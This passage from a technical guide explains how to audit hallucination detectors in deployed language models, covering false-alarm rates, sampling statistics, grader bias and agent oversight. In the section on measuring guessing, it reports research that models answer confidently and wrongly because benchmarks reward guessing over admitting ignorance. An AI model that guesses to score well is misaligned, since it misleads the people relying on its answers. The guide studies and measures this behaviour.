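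|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples (semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT) | Text | About 4 to 20 | None | Answers that change from sample to sample | Errors repeated in every sample |
| Token probabilities of one answer (Calibrated Entropy Score) | Token probabilities | None | None, or a few hundred correct answers | Answers with hesitant words | Fluent, confident errors |
| Stated confidence | Text | None, or one short call | None | Depends heavily on the model and task | Errors the model states with high confidence |
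| Classifier trained on local questions | Text | Depends on the scores it uses | Thousands of graded answers | Repeated errors on familiar kinds of question | Errors on new kinds of question |
| Entity probe | Activations | None | Thousands of long answers checked by web search | False names and dates in long answers | False connections between real names |
| Grounding check (HaluGate) | Text and source documents | None | None, if the detector is already trained | Claims that contradict the source | Errors copied from the source |

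The label column shows only the labels each method needs to produce a score. Setting a threshold or interpreting the scores as error rates requires graded answers for every method.

For a closed model behind an API, stated confidence and a few repeated answers to the same question are a sensible start. Neither method is reliably better, so the auditor should try both on graded questions from the deployed system. A classifier can then combine the two. Mbacke and colleagues argue that training the classifier needs no additional data, because operators should test any detector on labelled questions before deployment. But the labels used for training can't also be used for the final test.

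On a self-hosted model, a linear probe can score every answer with very little extra compute. Semantic entropy is still useful for the audit itself, where a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter, and cases where the two scores disagree can point to errors that the model repeats.

A retrieval system needs a grounding check, which tests whether the retrieved documents support the answer, and failures should be flagged separately from high uncertainty. Relying on an uncertainty score alone is risky because adding almost any document tends to lower the score. Someone also has to check the documents themselves, since an answer that repeats a document's error can pass the grounding check.

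### Flags when errors are rare

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Right | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The detector flags four out of five errors, but only 30% of the answers it flags are wrong. The 100 errors it misses are among the 8,650 unflagged answers, which nobody would review.

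With the same detector, 67% of flagged answers would be wrong if the system erred on 20% of questions, but only 7% if it erred on 1%. For a fairly accurate system, reducing false alarms therefore improves the flags more than catching more errors does. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise the share of flagged answers that are wrong from 30% to 46%, while catching every error would raise it only to 34%.

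Withholding every flagged answer would block 950 right answers along with 400 wrong ones, which makes sense only if a false answer does at least 2.4 times as much harm as withholding a right one. Sending the flagged answers to reviewers avoids this loss but takes about 68 hours at three minutes per answer.

Reviewers can spend much of an audit on false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic checker raised 606 flags on answers about European cardiology guidelines. Only 284 (47%) marked real hallucinations. Of the rest, 235 were mistakes by the checker, 50 came from differences between sources, and 37 came from version mismatches.

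The study had four experimental arms, and the number of arms that flagged an item helped to show which flags to trust. Of the 55 items that all four flagged, 31 were real hallucinations (56%), compared with 13 of the 50 that only one arm flagged (26%). Reviewing only the 55 items flagged by all four would have found 31 of the 59 items with confirmed hallucinations, with about a third of the work. But items that two arms flagged were no more likely to be real hallucinations (23%) than items that only one flagged.

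### Estimating the error rate from 400 checked answers

To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor can check a random sample from each group. Suppose graders check 200 flagged answers and find 60 wrong, then check 200 unflagged answers and find 2 wrong. The rates are 30% and 1%. Weighting them by the size of each group gives

0.135 × 30% + 0.865 × 1% = 4.9%.

The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. Each group contributes W²p(1 − p)/n to the squared standard error, where W is the group's share of all answers, n is the number of its answers that were checked, and p is the error rate among those checked. The two groups together give a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. Checking 400 answers drawn at random from the whole system would give 1.08 points, and reducing that to 0.75 would take about 830 random checks.

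Splitting the 400 checks equally is close to ideal here. The best split, about 170 flagged answers and 230 unflagged ones, would lower the standard error only to 0.74.

Flagged answers contain most of the errors, but an audit that checks only those answers gives no information about the errors the detector missed. In this example, it would estimate about 405 errors, or 4.1% of all answers. The missed errors are likely to be false answers that the model repeats every time, since these usually get low uncertainty scores. The audit would then underestimate how often the system is confidently wrong.

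The unflagged group is also the main source of statistical uncertainty. Finding two errors in 200 answers gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.6% for the true error rate. Among 8,650 answers, that means between 10 and 310 missed errors, so the detector might be catching from 57% to 98% of all errors. Even if the graders had found no errors in the 200, about 130 could remain. An auditor who wants to know how much a detector misses should therefore devote more of the budget to unflagged answers.

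*Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the scores differently. It starts from a predicted chance of error for every answer, then corrects the average prediction with a random sample of checked answers:

estimate = (average prediction over all answers) + (average of label − prediction over checked answers).

The label is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the predictions average 6.0% over all 10,000 answers. In a checked sample they average 6.2%, but only 5.0% of the answers are wrong. The correction is 5.0 − 6.2 = −1.2 points, so the estimated error rate for all 10,000 answers is 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8%.

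With this correction, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not systematically too high or too low. Good predictions make it more precise because label minus prediction then varies less than the label. But if the only prediction is 30% for a flagged answer and 1% for an unflagged one, a random sample of 400 has a standard error of 0.97 points, compared with 1.08 without the correction and 0.75 from checking equal numbers in each group. Most of the gain in precision here comes from choosing which answers to check. An auditor with finer predictions can combine the two methods by applying the correction within each group.

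### Keeping false alarms below a set rate

An operator with limited reviewing time may want to guarantee that the detector flags no more than, say, 10% of right answers. With one score, this takes a calibration set of answers known to be correct. If s is the new answer's score and the set C contains |C| correct answers, compute

p = (1 + number of answers in C that score s or higher) / (1 + |C|).

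A conformal p-value compares a new answer's uncertainty score with the scores of a set of answers known to be correct. It is small when few of those answers score as high as the new one. If nine of 500 correct answers score at least as high, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(500 + 1), or about 0.02. Flagging answers with a p-value of 0.10 or less wrongly flags at most 10% of correct answers on average, provided that new correct answers resemble those in the set.

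Using several detectors at once makes false alarms more frequent. If four independent detectors each flag 10% of right answers, at least one of them will flag 34%. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, correct for this. They sort the p-values of K scores from smallest to largest and raise a flag if, for any position j, the j-th p-value is at most

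(α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))) × (j/K),

where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and ε is a small safety margin. For four scores, α = 0.10 and ε = 0.1, the limits are 0.011, 0.022, 0.033 and 0.044. Suppose the p-values are 0.015, 0.020, 0.30 and 0.60. The smallest is above its limit, but the second is below its own, so the answer gets a flag. Two fairly unusual scores can therefore raise a flag that neither would raise alone.

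If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays below α with high probability. The required size doesn't depend on the language model or the dataset. In tests with four model families and two question sets, the combined method gave more consistent results than the individual scores, some of which worked well only for certain pairings of model and question set.

The guarantee depends on what counts as a correct answer. Li and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and put a question in the correct group only if at least 18 passed a word-overlap test. A question the model answers correctly 15 times out of 20 is outside that group, so the audit may flag its correct answers more often than α allows. An operator who grades individual answers should build the calibration set from those grades.

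You also can't tell from a limit on false alarms how many errors the detector will catch or how many of its flags will be right. The detector in the table of 10,000 answers meets a 10% limit, yet 70% of its flags are false alarms.

### Checking the graders

A faulty grader can make a detector look much better than it is. Many published tests have used Rouge-L, the word-overlap measure in Li and colleagues' test, to decide which answers are right. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital city of France is Paris", only one of the model's seven words matches. The usual version of the score is then 2 × 1/(1 + 7) = 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 marks this correct answer as wrong.

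When a grader marks a correct answer wrong because it is long, a detector that multiplies token probabilities without correcting for length also scores the answer as uncertain. The detector then appears to have caught an error, but both results are due to the answer's length.

Santilli, Golinski and colleagues described this shared bias in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025). Of the grading methods they compared, language models acting as judges were among the least affected by length. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues found that the measured performance of several established detectors fell by as much as 45.9% when a language model replaced Rouge as the grader. Answer length alone did about as well as some complex detectors. An auditor should therefore include answer length as a baseline and be suspicious of any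 detector that barely improves on it.

Answer keys can be wrong too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated review of MedCalc, a test of calculating medical scores from patient information. Five copies of an AI agent examined each of the 1,047 reference answers, and at least four of the five found 279 of them (27%) suspicious. The typical problems were a wrong value taken from the patient's record, a flawed scoring rule, and a question that the record couldn't answer. These are an AI's suspicions, so the true share of wrong reference answers may differ. When a model confidently disagrees with the key, someone should check the key as well.

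Grading errors matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and the grader misses 10% of those but also marks 3% of right answers as wrong. The measured error rate is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.4%.

More than a third of the apparent errors are grading mistakes. If experts regrade a random subset, the auditor can estimate both kinds of mistake and correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate).

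Here the corrected rate is (0.0735 − 0.03)/0.87, or 5%. The correction becomes unreliable when the grader's error rates come from a small sample, so it can't replace good grading.

### Measuring whether a system guesses

An audit can also measure how a system responds to questions it can't answer correctly. This requires questions with known answers but doesn't require an uncertainty score.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. The tenth,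 WildBench, gives some credit for admitting ignorance, but may give more to a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and no points for "I don't know". If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) An auditor can ask the same questions with different thresholds in the prompt and check whether the model declines more often, and errs less often, as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, which doesn't require the model to state a probability.

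Their explanation of why guessing persists is based on a proof and the survey of benchmarks. It doesn't include an experiment that trains the same model under both scoring rules. Xie and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results, described earlier, give some separate support because rewarding only right answers made the tested model's confidence less reliable.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for each wrong answer from a commercial retrieval product, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty because it measures how they behave as sold. Suppose one product gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, while another gets 60 right and 5 wrong and declines 35. The first has higher accuracy, but its penalised score is 70 − 4 × 30 = −50, compared with 60 − 4 × 5 = 40 for the second.

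Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the threshold because, without one, no single model can be best for every purpose. In the example, the first product would score higher with any penalty below 0.4. An auditor can still reasonably leave the threshold out when testing a finished product, since its users won't state one either. The auditor then has to choose a penalty that fits the harm of a false answer and report how the result changes with other penalties.

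The best-known regular measurement of guessing is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in business, law, health, software and other fields. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs it. Its "hallucination rate" is not the share of answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

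It is the share of questions the model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. The company also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, and Grok 4 to about 39%.

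By late 2026, models answered far more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads version 1.1 of the test with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 12/21, or 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, shared by Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

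A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, although it still gives only 10 wrong answers.

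An auditor should report right, wrong and declined answers separately. On these questions, roughly 13% of the answers Claude Fable 5.2 attempted were wrong (12 of 91), which is the figure that matters to someone reading an answer. A system with web search might do better or worse than the model alone. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy-only grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful, so an audit of a retrieval system should include questions that its documents can't answer.

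### Finding the cause and testing the remedy

The operator can't tell from an error rate what to fix, so the next step is to take a sample of confirmed errors, along with flagged answers that turned out to be right, and test for causes. Most of these tests change one thing and check whether the answer improves.

| Suspected cause | Test | Action | Evidence that the action helps |
|---|---|---|---|
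| Ambiguous question | Write clarifications and see whether the answer changes with them | Ask the user | Accuracy rose 9.5 points on vague medical questions, with simulated replies |
| Several valid answers | Grade each of the differing answers | Accept them, or ask for a full list | No direct comparison |
| Knowledge gap | Add a trustworthy document and ask again | Retrieve documents | Large gains in two studies, though neither compared other remedies |
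| Fact learned but not recalled | Let the model reason before answering | Allow reasoning | Reasoning models recovered 40–65% of such facts |
| Wording sensitivity | Ask in about ten wordings | Combine answers to several wordings | Various correction methods fixed about 30% of wording-dependent errors |
| Sampling randomness | Compare sampled answers with the greedy one | Lower the temperature if the greedy answer is right | No test on errors diagnosed this way |
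| Faulty reasoning | Supply all the facts and see whether the error remains | Check the steps with a program or an expert | No test on errors diagnosed this way |
| Wrong or outdated document | Compare it with the current original | Correct the collection | Follows directly if the answer copied the error |

An error can pass more than one of these tests. If rewording the prompt and adding a document would each correct the answer, it makes sense to try the easier remedy first. The auditor should then test that remedy on new questions, because a remedy chosen for a particular set of errors will look better on that set than on other questions.

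A test on outpatient prescriptions strongly supports using retrieval when a model lacks knowledge. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model reviewed 213 prescriptions, first on its own and then with drug information added. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42 prescriptions without the information and 10 with it. The errors without it were wrong dosing advice (19), drug interactions that the package insert didn't mention (16), and wrong claims about what a drug treats (7).

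Using the same prescriptions both times makes the comparison more reliable. In 33 cases a hallucination appeared only without the information, and in one case only with it. McNemar's test for paired results uses only these cases, where the outcome changed:

(|33 − 1| − 1)² / (33 + 1) = 28.3.

A value above 3.8 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Two reviewers agreed well on what counted as a hallucination, with Cohen's kappa above 0.8 in both conditions. But the study added information to every prescription, so it doesn't show that an auditor could have predicted which errors the information would correct.

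Eight of the 10 prescriptions that still had hallucinations involved drug interactions, mostly in patients taking more than two drugs. The information was available, but the model had to combine several documents. In the cardiology audit, too, most confirmed errors were not inventions. Wrong numeric thresholds accounted for 42%, mistakes in the strength or logic of a recommendation for 24%, and invented attributions for 10%.

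*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also reports that physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. If that holds for a given system, adding documents would not fix most of its remaining errors.

These percentages describe the errors that remained, so they are compatible with the large benefit from drug information. Retrieval can remove many knowledge errors and leave a smaller number of errors, mostly in reasoning. The split must also depend on the task. Kim, Jeong and colleagues had physicians examine answers about published case reports. The tasks included putting clinical events in order and interpreting laboratory results, where the report supplies many of the facts. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education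 and healthcare*, a review of the field, also cautions that the finding comes from a single study and dataset.

An auditor can measure how many of a system's errors come from missing facts and how many from faulty reasoning by giving the model every fact it needs and counting the errors that remain. Uncertainty scores alone are unlikely to separate the two, because a model can be as confident in a faulty chain of reasoning as in a sound one.

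### Repeating the audit after a change

An audit's results apply only to the version of the system, the mix of questions, and the set of documents it tested. Replacing the model can change them substantially. On the older AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, and Astra was at least as accurate. A threshold tuned for Sol could be badly wrong for Astra.

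Documents also change, so an answer can conflict with the checker's reference without being invented if the two rely on different versions. The cardiology audit had 37 such version mismatches. Recording the version of each document, model and prompt makes these conflicts easier to identify.

Scores can change because the test has changed. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on it, although the models haven't become worse. An auditor who updates a test set should run the old and new versions side by side once, to separate the effect of the new questions from any change in the system.

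The share of answers flagged is easy to track between audits but hard to interpret. In the table of 10,000 answers, it is 13.5%. If the error rate doubled to 10% and the detector worked as before, the share would rise to 17%. The same rise would occur if the error rate stayed the same and the false alarm rate went up from 10% to 13.7%, perhaps because users had started asking more questions with several valid answers. If an outdated document made the system repeat a new error with confidence, the share might not rise at all.

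Only new labels can distinguish these cases, and small samples reveal only large changes. With 400 checked answers in each of two audits, the standard error of the difference is about 1.06 points, so a rise from 5% to 6% could easily be chance, but a rise of more than about two points probably wouldn't be. Detecting a one-point change would take roughly 1,800 checked answers per audit. Asking a fixed set of questions before and after each update allows a more sensitive comparison, because the auditor can count which answers changed, as in the prescription study. This should supplement the fresh sample, which is the only one that reflects what users are asking now.

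### Auditing agents that take many steps

An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as searching records, running calculations and writing a report. Small error rates add up over these steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the agent succeeds only 82% of the time. False alarms add up too. A detector that flags 10% of correct steps would flag at least one step in 88% of flawless 20-step runs, if the flags are independent. To flag only about 10% of flawless runs, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step.

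A simpler approach is to score only the finished result. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the data company Scale AI with 16 agent systems and 750 cases. Each agent read a patient's records and answered an audit question, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict, cited its evidence and stated its confidence. An oversight policy then determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician.

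Models with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

Both figures are high for such a small improvement. A perfect reviewer who picked cases at random would need to see only about 13% of Sonnet 5's cases to raise its average accuracy from 72.5% to 76%. The study's stricter standard probably explains some of the gap, because it requires statistical evidence that the system meets the target, not just an average that reaches it. The study may also have assumed imperfect reviewers. Either way, the result is weak evidence that these agents' confidence identified their errors well.

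Chatrath and colleagues' procedure is a good model for other audits. They choose the cheapest policy that meets the target on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on cases they didn't use to choose it. The definition of success can also cover how the agent reached its verdict. An agent that correctly rules out kidney injury without looking up the patient's earlier blood tests could be marked as failing, because the same shortcut may give a wrong verdict for the next patient.

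They also distinguish between reviewing finished work and stepping in while the agent is running. An auditor can test thresholds for finished work on saved runs, since accepting or rejecting a report doesn't change how the agent produced it. But a warning at step 5 that makes the agent ask a question or repeat a search may change every later step. The saved run doesn't contain those changes, so the auditor has to run the agent again, in a test environment if its actions could do harm.
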